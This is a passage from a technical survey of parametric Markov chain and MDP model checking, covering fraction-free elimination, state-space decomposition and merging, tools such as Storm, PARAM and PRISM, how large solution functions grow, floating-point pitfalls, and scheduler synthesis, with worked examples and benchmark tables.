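Baier and colleagues avoid the search for common divisors altogether. Their method, fraction-free Gaussian elimination, goes back at least to the mathematician Camille Jordan in the nineteenth century, but nobody had applied it to parametric Markov chains. It clears the entries below the diagonal by cross-multiplication, so all entries remain polynomials. In step m, the entry in row i and column j becomes

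(a_mm · a_ij − a_im · a_mj) / a_(m−1,m−1).

Without the division, the degrees could double at every step. The divisor is the diagonal entry used in the previous step (or 1 in the first step), and Sylvester's identity guarantees that it divides the numerator exactly. Because this factor is known in advance, the program doesn't have to search for it.

For example, if a matrix has rows (2, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 4), the first step uses the 2 in the corner to turn the lower right block into the rows (5, 1) and (1, 7). The second step computes 5 · 7 − 1 · 1 = 34 and divides by the same 2 to get 17, the determinant. When the entries are polynomials, the last diagonal entry is also the determinant, which is 1−pq for the die.

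If the original entries have degree at most d, the entries after m steps have degree at most (m+1)d. For any fixed number of parameters, the computation therefore takes polynomial time. The resulting fractions may still contain common factors, which have to be cancelled at the end if lowest terms are needed. State elimination already gives its results in lowest terms. Baier and colleagues report the following best times, with a limit of 30 minutes.

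| Model | Parameters | State elimination | Fraction-free | Cancelling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 states | 30 | 39.8 s | 0.12 s | 1.6 s |
| Fully connected, 6 states | 42 | no result | 18.7 s | 24.2 s |
| Herman, 9 processes | 1 | 204.9 s | 28.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Israeli-Jalfon, 5 processes, 4 tokens | 5 | 444.2 s | 175.5 s | 667.3 s |
| Crowds, 2,928 equations | 2 | 5.0 s | 342.5 s | no result |

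Fraction-free elimination helps most in small, densely connected models with many parameters. In the Israeli-Jalfon protocol, another scheme for passing tokens around a ring, it is faster only if we accept a function that is not in lowest terms. In the Crowds protocol, which hides the sender of a message by routing it through random members of a group, it is far slower. It helps little in chains without loops, because the functions there are polynomials, with no denominators to cancel.

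### Smaller pieces and smaller models

Dividing the chain into parts also makes elimination easier. Jansen and colleagues replace each strongly connected component by direct transitions from the states where the process enters it to the states the process reaches on leaving. In the die, s1 and s3 form such a component, which the process enters at s1. Before any return to s1, the process leaves for s4 with probability 1−q and for "one" with probability q(1−p). Since the process is certain to leave eventually, we can divide each probability by their sum, 1−pq, which gives (1−q)/(1−pq) for s4 and q(1−p)/(1−pq) for "one". Multiplying the first by p(1−p) gives the probability of "two" again.

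A larger component may contain nested loops. The program then temporarily removes the component's entrances, finds smaller components among the remaining states, and processes those first. It repeats this until every loop in an innermost component passes through one of that component's entrances.

Jansen and colleagues tested this decomposition and ordinary state elimination, both with factorised polynomials, against PARAM, the program Hahn and colleagues wrote for their method. The time limit was one hour.

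| Model | States | Decomposition | State elimination | PARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded retransmission | 10,378 | no result | 63 s | 3,203 s |
| Crowds | 198,201 | 80 s | 271 s | no result |
| NAND multiplexing | 35,113 | 352 s | 364 s | 78 s |

Factorised storage made state elimination about fifty times faster on the retransmission protocol. Decomposition helped most with the nested loops of Crowds, where it handled a version with 2.9 million states in about 17 minutes. The NAND model has no loops, and the new programs had to store many different polynomials for it. They used 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory, while PARAM needed 41 megabytes.

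None of these runs merged equivalent states beforehand, although merging can save more time than any refinement of the algebra. Two states are strongly bisimilar if we can divide the states into groups so that the two share a group and all members of a group have the same probability, as a function of the parameters, of moving into each group. Target states may share a group only with other target states. Weak bisimulation ignores steps within a group and compares only where the process goes when it leaves, so it can merge more states. Replacing each group with a single state preserves the probability of reaching the target, but weak bisimulation guarantees this only for parameter values at which every state can still reach the target.

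For the Crowds protocol, Hahn and colleagues used weak bisimulation to reduce a chain of 19,192 states to 33, which cut the elimination time from 504 seconds to less than one. The reduced chain had the same number of states whether the group had 5, 10, 15 or 20 honest members, because the size of the group affected only the probabilities. They also reduced a chain of 989,309 states to 367 and obtained its function in under six minutes, whereas elimination on the full chain did not finish within an hour.

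Other models have little symmetry. Hahn and colleagues could not merge any states in the model of Zeroconf, a protocol by which a new device picks a network address. Merging can also be slow. For one version of the retransmission protocol, merging took 55 minutes in Junges and colleagues' experiments and only halved the number of states.

Software engineers have another reason to split up a model, because they may want to evaluate a formula repeatedly while a system runs, for instance to check whether the system still meets its requirements after its environment changes. In *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation*, Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues (2021) propose a method for systems with complex behaviour and more than a few parameters, which they consider out of reach for existing techniques. A fragment is a part of the chain with one input state and one or more output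 states. Unlike a strongly connected component, it need not contain every loop that passes through it. The process may leave a fragment and later return to its input state, so a large component can be cut into several fragments.

The method described in *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (2022) computes formulas for each fragment separately, builds a smaller abstract model in which these formulas appear as single symbols, and then computes the formula for the abstract model. In the die, the loop between s1 and s3 could become a fragment with the formula α = (1−q)/(1−pq), and the abstract model would give pα(1−p). The final answer is the list of these formulas, which is equivalent to the single fraction but does not have to be multiplied out. To evaluate the list, one computes α first and inserts its value into the second formula. The saving is smaller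 if a later analysis needs the numerator and denominator as explicit polynomials.

### Tools

PARAM reads models in an extended version of PRISM's modelling language, merges equivalent states and then eliminates the remaining ones. It produces functions for reachability probabilities and expected rewards, and for the highest reachability probability in a parametric MDP. Hahn and colleagues released PARAM's source code under a free licence. PRISM later adopted the same method.

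Storm offers state elimination, Gaussian elimination and the matrix-squaring variant, and it stores polynomials in partly factored form, as Jansen and colleagues proposed. Besides reachability probabilities and expected rewards, it can compute functions for reaching a target within a given number of steps and for long-run averages. Baier and colleagues built their fraction-free method as an extension of Storm 1.2.1.

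PROPhESY is a Python toolbox that uses such programs to answer questions about regions. In version 2.0, which Junges and colleagues describe, it calls Storm to compute solution functions and passes them to SMT solvers, which decide whether a combination of equations and inequalities has a solution. PROPhESY then assembles the answers into a map of accepting and rejecting regions. It can also evaluate the function at individual parameter values to see where the border between these regions might lie. Junges and colleagues advise using exact fractions for this, because rounding errors can badly distort the value of a high-degree function.

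## How large the function becomes

State elimination always produces a single function, but that function may be too large to compute or store. Its size depends on the number of states, the degree of the polynomials and the number of parameters. Adding states lengthens the computation and allows higher degrees, but the function grows moderately when there are only one or two parameters. Adding parameters can make it grow exponentially, even in a chain with a few dozen states and no loops.

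### Counting the terms

An expanded polynomial is a sum of terms such as 3p²q, each a coefficient times powers of the parameters. If the polynomial has degree D, the exponents in each term add up to at most D. We can represent the exponents of k parameters by a row of D dots and k dividers. The number of dots before the first divider is the first exponent, the number between the first and second dividers is the second, and so on. Dots after the last divider are unused. There are C(D+k, k) = (D+k)!/(D!·k!) ways to place the dividers, so the polynomial has at most that many terms.

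| Degree | 1 parameter | 2 parameters | 5 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 3,003 | 184,756 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | about 97 million | about 47 trillion |

For a fixed number k of parameters, the bound on the number of terms grows only as the kth power of the degree D. If the transition probabilities are linear in the parameters, the degree is at most n, the number of states left in the equations. Baier and colleagues conclude that the numerator and the denominator then have at most C(n+k, k) terms each. With two parameters, doubling n therefore roughly quadruples the bound.

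Most functions stay well below this limit. The failure probability of the bounded retransmission protocol for 16 chunks has degree 96 in two parameters, both loss rates, which would allow 4,753 terms. But each loss rate occurs at only 48 states, so its exponent never exceeds 48, and at most 49 · 49 = 2,401 terms are possible. If every parameter occurs at only one state, and only linearly, all exponents are 0 or 1, so k parameters give at most 2^k terms, however many states the chain has.

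The number of terms also doesn't reflect the length of the coefficients, which can have many digits. Engelen and colleagues therefore measure the size of a written-out polynomial by multiplying its number of terms, its degree and the length of its largest coefficient.

### A short chain with a billion terms

Suppose a sender transmits a 1 through a row of n unreliable relays. Relay i passes on a 1 correctly with probability p_i and turns a 0 into a 1 with probability q_i. The chain has two states per layer, an upper one for a 1 and a lower one for a 0. Let r(i) be the probability that the bit is a 1 when it arrives at relay i. Then r(1) = 1, and the bit leaves relay i as a 1 with probability

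r(i+1) = r(i)·p_i + (1−r(i))·q_i = q_i + r(i)(p_i − q_i).

After one relay the probability is p_1. After two it is q_2 + p_1p_2 − p_1q_2, which has three terms. Each further relay multiplies the old expression by p_i − q_i, which doubles the number of terms, and then adds q_i. Nothing cancels, because every relay has new parameters, so after n relays there are 2ⁿ − 1 terms. With 30 relays, the chain has 61 states and 59 parameters, and its solution function has 1,073,741,823 terms.

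The explosion disappears if all relays are of the same type, so that every p_i equals p and every q_i equals q. The function is then

q + q(p−q) + q(p−q)² + … + q(p−q)ⁿ⁻² + p(p−q)ⁿ⁻¹,

which has n(n+1)/2 terms when written out. For 30 relays that is 465. The chain has the same states and transitions as before, and the degree is still 30, so the number of parameters accounts for the whole difference.

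Baier and colleagues give another loop-free family, with k parameters and only k+3 states. From the initial state, the process jumps to any other state with equal probability. At the ith of the k intermediate states, it reaches the target with probability x_i, and otherwise it moves on to a later intermediate state or fails, again with equal probabilities. The solution function has 2^k terms, one for every subset of the parameters. Writing them down takes exponential time, which disproves an earlier statement by Lanotte and colleagues that the function could be computed in polynomial time for any number of parameters. Their statement is true if the number of parameters is fixed.

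Chains of this kind arise in practice from Bayesian networks, which describe how random variables depend on one another using a table of probabilities for each variable. The row of relays is a simple Bayesian network. In *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks*, Salmani and Katoen (2021) translate networks with unknown table entries into loop-free parametric Markov chains. They warn that the function may grow exponentially with the number of unknown entries, which can be large.

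### Storing the function without writing it out

For the relays, we can simply leave the formula nested. With three relays it is

q_3 + (q_2 + p_1(p_2 − q_2))(p_3 − q_3).

In the nested form, each relay after the first adds one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition, so 30 relays need 87 operations. The written-out form has a billion terms because it repeats the same subexpressions.

Chains with loops have compact forms too, as arithmetic circuits. An arithmetic circuit is a list of additions and multiplications in which several later steps can use the same result. Engelen and colleagues prove that the numerator and denominator of every solution function have circuits whose size is polynomial in the size of the model. Their proof uses fraction-free elimination, but records each operation instead of carrying it out on polynomials. This gives on the order of n³ operations, some of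 which are divisions. A theorem by Volker Strassen then allows the divisions to be replaced with additions and multiplications without an exponential increase in size.

A polynomial-size circuit can still be large, and the step of the proof that shortens the longest sequence of dependent operations may more than cube the circuit's size. The approach has also led to practical algorithms. *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (2018) describes a version of state elimination that stores the functions as circuits. It is meant partly for checking systems as they run, when answers are needed quickly. Fang and colleagues use the same idea, naming a subexpression once and reusing it, in the lists of formulas they compute for fragments of a model.

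A circuit makes it easy to calculate the probability for given parameter values. A circuit that also computes the derivatives with respect to all parameters is larger only by a constant factor. But even with a small circuit, deciding whether a requirement holds throughout a region remains hard in general, as a later section explains.

### Measured sizes

Junges and colleagues measured the functions of 18 models from four families:

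- NAND multiplexing, a technique devised by John von Neumann, builds a reliable logic gate from many unreliable ones, and the question is how their failure rates affect the result.
- In Herman's protocol, the token ring from the previous section, the parameter p is the probability that a process passes its token on, and the quantity of interest is the expected time until only one token is left.
- In network scheduling, a controller sends packets to several users before a deadline, and the parameters describe how it randomises its decisions.
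- HECS is a model of a computer system with two unknown failure rates, for which they computed the expected time until the system breaks down.

They also used the bounded retransmission protocol, with the arrival of files modelled as a nondeterministic choice. This makes the model a parametric MDP, which has a separate function for every scheduler, so they left it out of these measurements.

The experiments ran on a server with 2.1 GHz processors, using one core at a time, with a limit of one hour and 16 GB of memory. The table shows the largest model from each family and two smaller NAND models. N is the number of copies of each signal in the NAND circuit, and K is the number of error-correcting stages. Two figures for terms are the counts for the numerator and the denominator. The last two columns show how many of the 18 configurations from the previous section finished and how long the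 fastest took.

| Model | States | Parameters | Terms | Finished | Best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman, 9 processes | 513 | 1 | 151 and 152 | 8 | 114 s |
| HECS | 145 | 2 | 408 and 425 | 16 | 3 s |
| NAND, K = 2, N = 20 | 154,942 | 2 | 2,106 | 15 | 15 s |
| NAND, K = 2, N = 30 | 681,362 | 2 | 4,653 | 13 | 111 s |
| NAND, K = 5, N = 30 | 1,697,732 | 2 | 10,260 | 1 | 3,031 s |
| Network scheduling | 392 | 52 | 1,377 | 16 | 0.12 s |

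The function for the largest NAND model has degree 330, which equals the number of gates in the circuit (11 rows of 30). It has far fewer terms than this degree would allow, but it could still only just be computed. Compared with the model above it in the table, the number of states and the number of terms each grew by a factor of about two and a half or less, while the best time grew by a factor of 27. The size of the final function cannot explain this increase in time. The program also has to handle the functions on millions of transitions during the computation, and in NAND models many of these functions differ from one another.

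For Herman's protocol, the numerator has degree 150 and the denominator has degree 152. The function gives the expected time to recovery, since the probability of recovery is 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1. A polynomial of degree 152 in one parameter can have 153 terms, and the denominator has all of them except the constant. The constant is missing because the denominator must be zero at p = 0, where no token ever moves and the expected time is infinite.

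Many parameters need not produce a huge function. The network model has 52 parameters, and its function has 1,377 terms. Junges and colleagues list the function's degree as 1, which must mean the highest power of any single parameter, because a polynomial of total degree 1 in 52 parameters has at most 53 terms. With exponents of 0 and 1, up to 2^52 terms would be possible, or about 4.5 quadrillion.

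Each extra time period in the schedule adds about the same number of states to the model but multiplies the number of terms in the function by more than four. With two, three and four periods, the model has 136, 262 and 392 states, and the function has 65, 289 and 1,377 terms. If this growth continued, ten periods would give over ten million terms.

### Large models and hard models

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, so the long running time of the largest NAND model does not show that the method fails on large models. Baier and colleagues took about three seconds to compute an expected cost for a contract-signing protocol with 7.5 million equations and one parameter, but none of their solvers could solve a fully connected chain with only seven states and 56 parameters within 30 minutes.

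As explained earlier, the denominator for these seven states has one term for each set of loops that have no state in common. There are 13,700 such sets, counting the empty one, so the polynomial is longer than the one for the NAND model, which has 1.7 million states. A computer can easily store 13,700 terms, but the intermediate steps are probably a greater obstacle. Fraction-free elimination multiplies polynomials before it divides the result, and the product of two polynomials with a thousand terms each can have up to a million terms.

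Few states and few parameters do not guarantee success either. For Herman's protocol with 11 processes, Baier and colleagues had only 181 equations in a single parameter after merging equivalent states, yet every solver exceeded the 30-minute limit. The protocol is difficult partly because it has so many transitions. With nine processes, it has about 39 per state, compared with fewer than two in the largest NAND model. Removing a state therefore takes many more updates, and the loops keep producing new fractions.

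These experiments may still be too favourable, because Junges and colleagues chose models with a limited number of parameters. They consider a complete analysis infeasible for systems with many parameters, but not simpler tasks such as finding one suitable value. Salmani and Katoen report that their tool for Bayesian networks, which uses several techniques for parametric chains, can handle several hundred parameters.

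A broader test gives a better idea of how often exact computation succeeds. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) compares programs on Markov chains from the PRISM benchmark collection, with parameters in place of the original probabilities. Each run had ten minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory on a desktop computer. The third row is for a new tool that analyses the model at several hundred parameter values and fits a simple polynomial to the results, rather than computing the exact function. A later section describes this method.

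| Program | Probabilities (936 cases) | Expected rewards (620 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, exact function | 522 | 153 |
| Storm, exact function | 576 | 224 |
| New tool, approximation | up to 629 | 302 |

Storm found the exact function in 62% of the probability cases and 36% of the reward cases. The cases are not all independent, because the same model appears several times with different parameter ranges, which do not affect the function.

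Some failures have causes other than the size of the function. The new tool solves only ordinary Markov chains, yet it failed on a third of the probability cases and half of the reward cases. In many of these, the model itself was probably too large to analyse hundreds of times within the limits. The function's size is the more likely obstacle in the 53 probability cases and 78 reward cases where the approximation succeeded and Storm's exact computation did not.

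Newer work has not repeated this comparison. Chi and colleagues assembled 2,997 benchmarks in 2026, but used them to test optimisation methods and left a new comparison with PRISM and Storm to future work. In 2025, Engelen and colleagues tested a way to shrink models beforehand by merging states with the same solution function. It ran quickly even on larger models and made some existing benchmarks smaller, but the largest reductions were on models they had built themselves.

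### Why rounding errors matter

Even after a program has found the function, evaluating it can give wrong results. Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. A written-out polynomial often contains huge terms with opposite signs that almost cancel, and their rounding errors can be larger than the result.

The retransmission protocol shows how severe this can be. If the loss rates are a and b, a file of 16 chunks gets through with probability (1−f³)^16, where f = a+b−ab. If we expand this and set both loss rates to 0.9, the absolute values of the terms add up to (1+(a+b+ab)³)^16, or about 2.4 · 10^20. There are at most 2,401 terms, so the largest absolute value is at least about 10^17. At that size, neighbouring floating-point numbers are more than 10 apart, so the rounding error in a single term can be larger than any probability.

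The original formula avoids this problem. It gives f = 0.99 and 1−f³ ≈ 0.03, whose 16th power is about 4 · 10^−25, so the transfer is practically certain to fail. The written-out form also works well if the loss rates are small. At 2% and 1%, the absolute values of the terms add up to barely more than 1, so hardly anything cancels. A few tests at realistic values could therefore miss the problem, but a program that maps the whole parameter space will encounter it.

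Fractions are also hard to evaluate accurately near the edge of the parameter space, where the numerator and denominator may both approach zero. The die yields "one" with probability (pq − p²q)/(1 − pq). If p and q both differ from 1 by 10^−10, each subtraction involves two nearly equal numbers and leaves only about six correct digits.

Exact fractions avoid these errors but are slower to work with because the numbers become very long. For instance, if p = 2/5, the denominator of p^330 has 231 digits.

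We can also insert the parameter values into the model first and then analyse an ordinary Markov chain. Adding up its paths numerically involves only products and sums of non-negative numbers, so there are no large terms to cancel. PROPhESY supports both approaches. The function is better when it is reasonably small and we need many evaluations, because we don't have to solve the equations again for each value. For a function with thousands of high-degree terms, solving the chain directly may be both faster and more accurate. Chi and colleagues give the same two reasons, slow analysis and numerical errors, for replacing the exact function with a low-degree polynomial.

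## Schedulers: one function for each way of choosing

The probability of reaching the target in a parametric MDP depends on the scheduler as well as on the parameters, so there is no single solution function. A memoryless scheduler turns the model into a parametric Markov chain, and state elimination then gives the function for that scheduler. At each parameter value, the highest and lowest reachability probabilities are the largest and smallest values among these functions.

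### Why memoryless schedulers are enough for known values

Suppose that all parameters have known values, and let x_s be the highest probability of reaching the target from state s. If the process takes action a in s, it moves to each state s' with probability P(s,a,s'). The best result that can follow is the average of the values x_s', weighted by these probabilities. The highest probability from s is the largest such average:

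x_s = max over a of Σ P(s,a,s') · x_s'.

The averages do not depend on how the process reached s, so an action that is best on the first visit is best on every later visit. A scheduler therefore cannot do better by remembering the past. It also cannot do better by choosing at random, because an average of several numbers never exceeds the largest of them.

When several actions attain the maximum in the equation, the best scheduler has to pick one that makes progress towards the target. Suppose one action in s reaches the target with probability 1/2 and another stays in s. Both attain the maximum, since staying only postpones the choice, but a scheduler that always stays never reaches the target.

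### The best scheduler changes with the parameters

Let p be the probability that the cloud service from the first section admits a request, and keep the numbers for repair and migration unchanged. Always repairing then recovers the request with probability 0.40p/(1−0.42p), and always migrating does so with probability 0.42p/(1−0.12p). Repair is better if p is above 50/321, or about 0.156, and migration is better below that. Repair is attractive because of the further attempts it allows, but these add little if the service rarely admits requests.

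Suppose we can choose between two bets on a coin that comes up heads with probability p. The "two heads" bet wins if two tosses come up heads, with probability p². The "one tail" bet wins if a single toss comes up tails, with probability 1−p. The bets are equally good when p² = 1−p, so the best choice switches at p = (√5−1)/2, or about 0.618. The highest probability of winning is 1−p up to this point and p² beyond it. Its graph has a kink there, so no single rational function describes it.

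The switching point is irrational, and programs use boxes with rational endpoints, so no box can begin or end there. However often we halve the interval from 0 to 1, one of the pieces still contains values from both sides of the switching point.

In general, the optimum is piecewise rational, meaning that the parameter space divides into parts, on each of which the optimum equals one scheduler's function. With one parameter, there are finitely many switching points. If the numerators and denominators have degree at most D, two different functions can agree at no more than 2D parameter values. With several parameters, the borders between the parts are usually curved.

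The number of functions to compare can be as large as the product of the numbers of actions in all states, which is 1,048,576 for 20 states with two actions each. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) gives a family of models with n+2 states and proves that at least 2ⁿ schedulers are needed to have a best one for every parameter value.

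An MDP with n states in a row can have 2ⁿ different best schedulers, depending on the parameter values. In state i, one action moves on with probability p_i and the other with probability 1−p_i, and otherwise the process fails. The first action is better when p_i is above 1/2, and the second is better when it is below. Each of the n parameters can be above or below 1/2 independently, so there are 2ⁿ combinations, each with a different best scheduler.

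Many standard models are much simpler because the same scheduler is best for all parameter values. Arming, Bartocci and colleagues (2018), in *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs*, give the bounded retransmission protocol and Zeroconf as examples. They name only one exception among PARAM's benchmarks, a consensus protocol.

### Choices as extra parameters

An early method turned the choices themselves into parameters. Daws had suggested the idea, and Hahn and colleagues carried it out in 2010. For a state with k actions, they introduce k−1 new parameters that can only be 0 or 1, and at most one of them may be 1. A parameter with value 1 selects its action, and if all are 0, the process takes the one remaining action. The result is a parametric Markov chain. The two bets need only one new parameter v, and the chain's solution function is

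v·p² + (1−v)(1−p).

Setting v to 1 or 0 recovers the functions of the two schedulers.

A single run of state elimination thus covers all schedulers. Merging equivalent states beforehand can remove the new parameters if the choices make no difference to the result. PARAM's *Case Studies* describe a retransmission model for files of 512 chunks. The model has 80,142 states and 1,036 extra parameters, and merging removed all of these parameters. Merging took 292 seconds and elimination took 52 seconds. Without merging, the computation did not finish within an hour.

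If the extra parameters do not disappear, however, we have to try every permitted combination of 0s and 1s, and there may be as many combinations as schedulers. Hahn, Han and Zhang (2011), in *Synthesis for PCTL in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, abandoned the coding partly for this reason, and also because it could not be extended to nested requirements, for example that the next state is very likely to be one from which the expected cost is low.

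The coding can also give wrong minimum probabilities. Suppose a state has one action that leads to the target and another that returns to the same state. The coded chain moves to the target with probability v and stays with probability 1−v, so state elimination gives v/v = 1. The true minimum is 0, because a scheduler can stay for ever. The same error arose earlier with p/p, where we could often leave out the boundary value p = 0, but here v = 0 represents a valid scheduler.

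The coding is also useful for schedulers with limited information. In PARAM's model of the game Mastermind, one player guesses a secret code. An ordinary scheduler's choices can depend on the whole state, including the code, so the first guess would always be correct. The model therefore uses extra parameters, which may take any value from 0 to 1, to restrict the scheduler to what the player knows. An optimisation program then finds the best values for these parameters. For codes with two positions and two colours, the highest probability of finding the code within two guesses is 0.75.

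### Listing every scheduler

If a model is small, we can list all its schedulers. *SEA-PARAM* (Arming, Bartocci and Sokolova, 2017) computes the function of every memoryless scheduler without randomness and then compares the functions over the whole parameter range. It is meant for a user who cannot measure the parameters but still has to choose a scheduler.

A scheduler that is best at every parameter value is called dominant and is the obvious choice. If none exists, the choice depends on what the user wants. An optimistic scheduler has the highest maximum reachability probability, a pessimistic scheduler has the highest minimum, and an expectation scheduler has the highest average. The average assumes that all parameter values are equally likely unless the user supplies another distribution. Other criteria favour schedulers whose probability varies little across parameter values.

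For the two bets, with p between 0.4 and 0.8, the probabilities of winning are:

| Bet | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.373 |
| One tail | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.400 |

Neither bet is dominant. "Two heads" is the optimistic choice, while "one tail" is the pessimistic choice and has the better average.

Arming, Bartocci and Sokolova tested their program on a robot that walks through a grid and sometimes slips sideways. Grids of 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 cells had between 4 and 864 schedulers, and the program computed all their functions within 14 seconds. A 4 by 4 grid with a single parameter had 4,478,976 schedulers, which gave 2,010,270 different functions. Computing these functions took about 25 hours on a 40-core machine, and finding the optimistic schedulers took another 12 hours. The method is therefore practical only for very small models.

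### One box at a time

Hahn, Han and Zhang avoid listing the schedulers. They divide the parameter space into boxes and look for a single scheduler that is optimal throughout each box. They use the demonic reading, so a requirement of the form "at least" concerns the lowest reachability probability. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the largest undecided box and insert the parameter values at its centre. This gives an ordinary MDP, for which standard methods find a scheduler with the lowest reachability probability.
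2. Keep this scheduler and compute its solution function f_s for every state s, not just for the start.
3. For every state s and every action a, check that f_s ≤ Σ P(s,a,s') · f_s' throughout the box.
4. If all these inequalities hold, compare the function for the start state with the threshold. If the whole box passes or the whole box fails, record the result.
5. Otherwise, halve the box along its longest side and return both halves to the list of undecided boxes.

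The algorithm stops when the undecided boxes cover less than a chosen share of the parameter space.

Each inequality in step 3 compares following the scheduler throughout with taking action a once and then following the scheduler. If no such deviation lowers the probability anywhere in the box, the scheduler is optimal throughout it. For the highest probability, the inequalities are reversed.

Suppose we want the highest probability of success in the cloud service for p between 0.1 and 0.9. At the centre, p = 0.5, repair is the better action. Once the service has admitted a request, always repairing succeeds with probability g = 0.40/(1−0.42p). Migrating once and then always repairing succeeds with probability 0.42 + 0.12p·g. Migrating first lowers the probability from 0.506 to 0.450 at p = 0.5, but raises it from 0.418 to 0.425 at p = 0.1. The check therefore fails, and we split the box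 at p = 0.5. Repair passes the check in the upper half but fails it in the lower half, where further splitting narrows the undecided interval around the switching point at p = 0.156.

Each box needs one inequality for each pair of a state and an action. With 20 states and two actions each, that makes 40 inequalities, whereas a complete list would contain over a million functions. However, we may have to repeat the work for many boxes.

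The algorithm also handles requirements with a time limit. The best action may then depend on how many steps are left, so the scheduler has to count steps, and the algorithm works backwards from the last step. In earlier work, Fribourg and André started from one parameter value, found an optimal scheduler for it and computed the set of values for which that scheduler stays optimal. Hahn, Han and Zhang instead cover the whole parameter space and use different schedulers in different boxes.

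### Why passing the check proves optimality

Checking single deviations is enough, even though another scheduler may differ in many states at once. For the highest probability, let f_s be the probability under the scheduler that passed the check, and let τ be any other scheduler. Following τ for one step and then returning to the original scheduler cannot raise the probability. This holds in every state, so by induction, following τ for any number n of steps before returning cannot raise it either. The probability that τ reaches the target within n steps is therefore at most f_s. Since this holds for every n, the probability that τ ever reaches the target is also at most f_s.

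For the lowest probability, the same reasoning shows that following τ for n steps and then returning gives at least f_s. This total is the probability that τ has reached the target within n steps, plus a contribution from the runs that have not yet reached it. As n grows, these runs end up, with probability 1, in states where τ avoids the target forever. If f is 0 in all such states, the contribution of these runs tends to 0, so τ reaches the target with probability at least f_s.

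The inequalities, which Winkler and colleagues also use as a test for minimal schedulers, are sufficient only if f is 0 wherever some scheduler can avoid the target for ever. Suppose a state has one action that stays put and another that reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise fails. The optimality equation for the lowest probability is x = min(x, 1/2), and every number from 0 to 1/2 solves it. The lowest probability is 0, because a scheduler can stay for ever. But the scheduler that takes the other action has f = 1/2 and still satisfies both inequalities, which become 1/2 ≤ 1/2.

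The algorithm meets this condition because it starts with a scheduler that is optimal at the centre of the box. At the centre, f is therefore 0 in every state from which some scheduler can avoid the target. Whether f is 0 in a state and whether some scheduler can avoid the target from there both depend only on the graph. Hahn, Han and Zhang assume that all values in the box are graph-preserving, so f is 0 in these states throughout the box.

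Without this assumption, the set of such states can change. Junges and colleagues give a small parametric MDP in which no scheduler can avoid the target from the initial state if the parameter is 1/2, but some scheduler can if it is 0.

### The consensus protocol

Hahn, Han and Zhang tested their algorithm on a protocol by James Aspnes and Maurice Herlihy that lets several processes agree on a common value. The processes share a counter that starts at 0. On its turn, process i lowers the counter with probability p_i and raises it otherwise. It then reads the counter and votes 1 if the value is at most −KN, or 2 if it is at least KN, where N is the number of processes and K is a constant. If the value is between these bounds, the process continues. The scheduler decides which process goes next. The experiments used two processes and therefore two parameters, p_1 and p_2.

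The first requirement was that, under every scheduler, both processes vote 2 with probability at least (K−1)/(2K), which is 1/4 for K = 2. Only two schedulers mattered. Each gives one of the processes every turn until that process has voted, and which scheduler is worse changes at the diagonal p_1 = p_2.

No box that crosses the diagonal can pass the check, because neither scheduler is optimal on both sides. The algorithm therefore leaves a chain of undecided boxes along the diagonal, even where the requirement holds on both sides or fails on both sides. The same happens with the two bets. The better bet always wins with probability at least 0.382, so a requirement of at least 0.35 holds for every p, but the algorithm can never decide the box that contains p = 0.618. Parameter lifting, which a later section explains, does not need a fixed scheduler for each box.

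The second requirement was that the expected number of steps until both processes have voted exceeds 25. This number is largest at p_1 = p_2 = 1/2, where the counter does not tend to drift in either direction. For this requirement, the best scheduler changed along four lines, and the algorithm needed eight schedulers, some of which switch between the processes.

The table shows running times in seconds on a 2.66 GHz processor, with up to 5% of the parameter space left undecided. For each requirement, the first row gives the time to find the lowest value as a function on each box, and the second also includes the time to compare it with the threshold. A dash means the run exceeded the 90-minute limit.

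| K | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 272 | 400 | 528 | 656 | 784 | 912 |
| Probability | 4.7 | 13.7 | 31.7 | 65.5 | 123.4 | 272.6 |
| Probability, with threshold | 22.8 | 56.7 | 116.1 | 215.2 | 374.6 | 657.4 |
| Expected steps | 287.8 | 4,610.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Expected steps, with threshold | 944.7 | – | – | – | – | – |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of states grew by a factor of 3.4, while the time to compute the lowest probability grew by a factor of 58. Expected steps were harder still to compute, because they needed more schedulers and the program could not use weak bisimulation to shrink the chains. These models are small compared with those in the previous sections, where state elimination handled chains with hundreds of thousands of states.

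Even these times depend on the program checking each inequality only at the corners of a box and at some random points inside it. Exact solvers would have guaranteed the answer for the whole box, but they had not finished a single box after several minutes. The proof of optimality assumes an exact check, so it does not cover the results of this experiment.

### Functions with regions in PRISM

According to the PRISM manual page *Parametric Model Checking*, the result for a parametric MDP is a list of boxes, each with a rational function or a verdict. By default, PRISM may leave up to 5% of the parameter space undecided, and it tries to merge neighbouring boxes with the same result.

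For the two bets, halving the interval from 0 to 1 as often as this precision requires gives:

| Values of p | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 19/32 | 1−p |
| 19/32 to 5/8 | undecided |
| 5/8 to 1 | p² |

The undecided part makes up about 3% of the interval. A higher precision would shrink it but never remove it.

PRISM computes the functions without rounding errors, but it still checks boxes approximately, at their edges and at five random points by default, so it can miss a violation. Suppose we want to know whether the die yields "two" with probability at most 0.17 when q is 1/2 and p is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability is below 0.09 at both ends of the interval but rises to about 0.172 near p = 0.586. It exceeds 0.17 on only about 12% of the interval, so there is about a 53% chance that all five random points miss the violation. Using more points reduces this chance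 but cannot eliminate it.

### Choosing before the parameters are known

In all these methods, the best scheduler may change with the parameters, as if the operator could measure them before choosing. An operator who cannot measure them needs a robust scheduler, a single scheduler that meets the requirement at every parameter value in the region.

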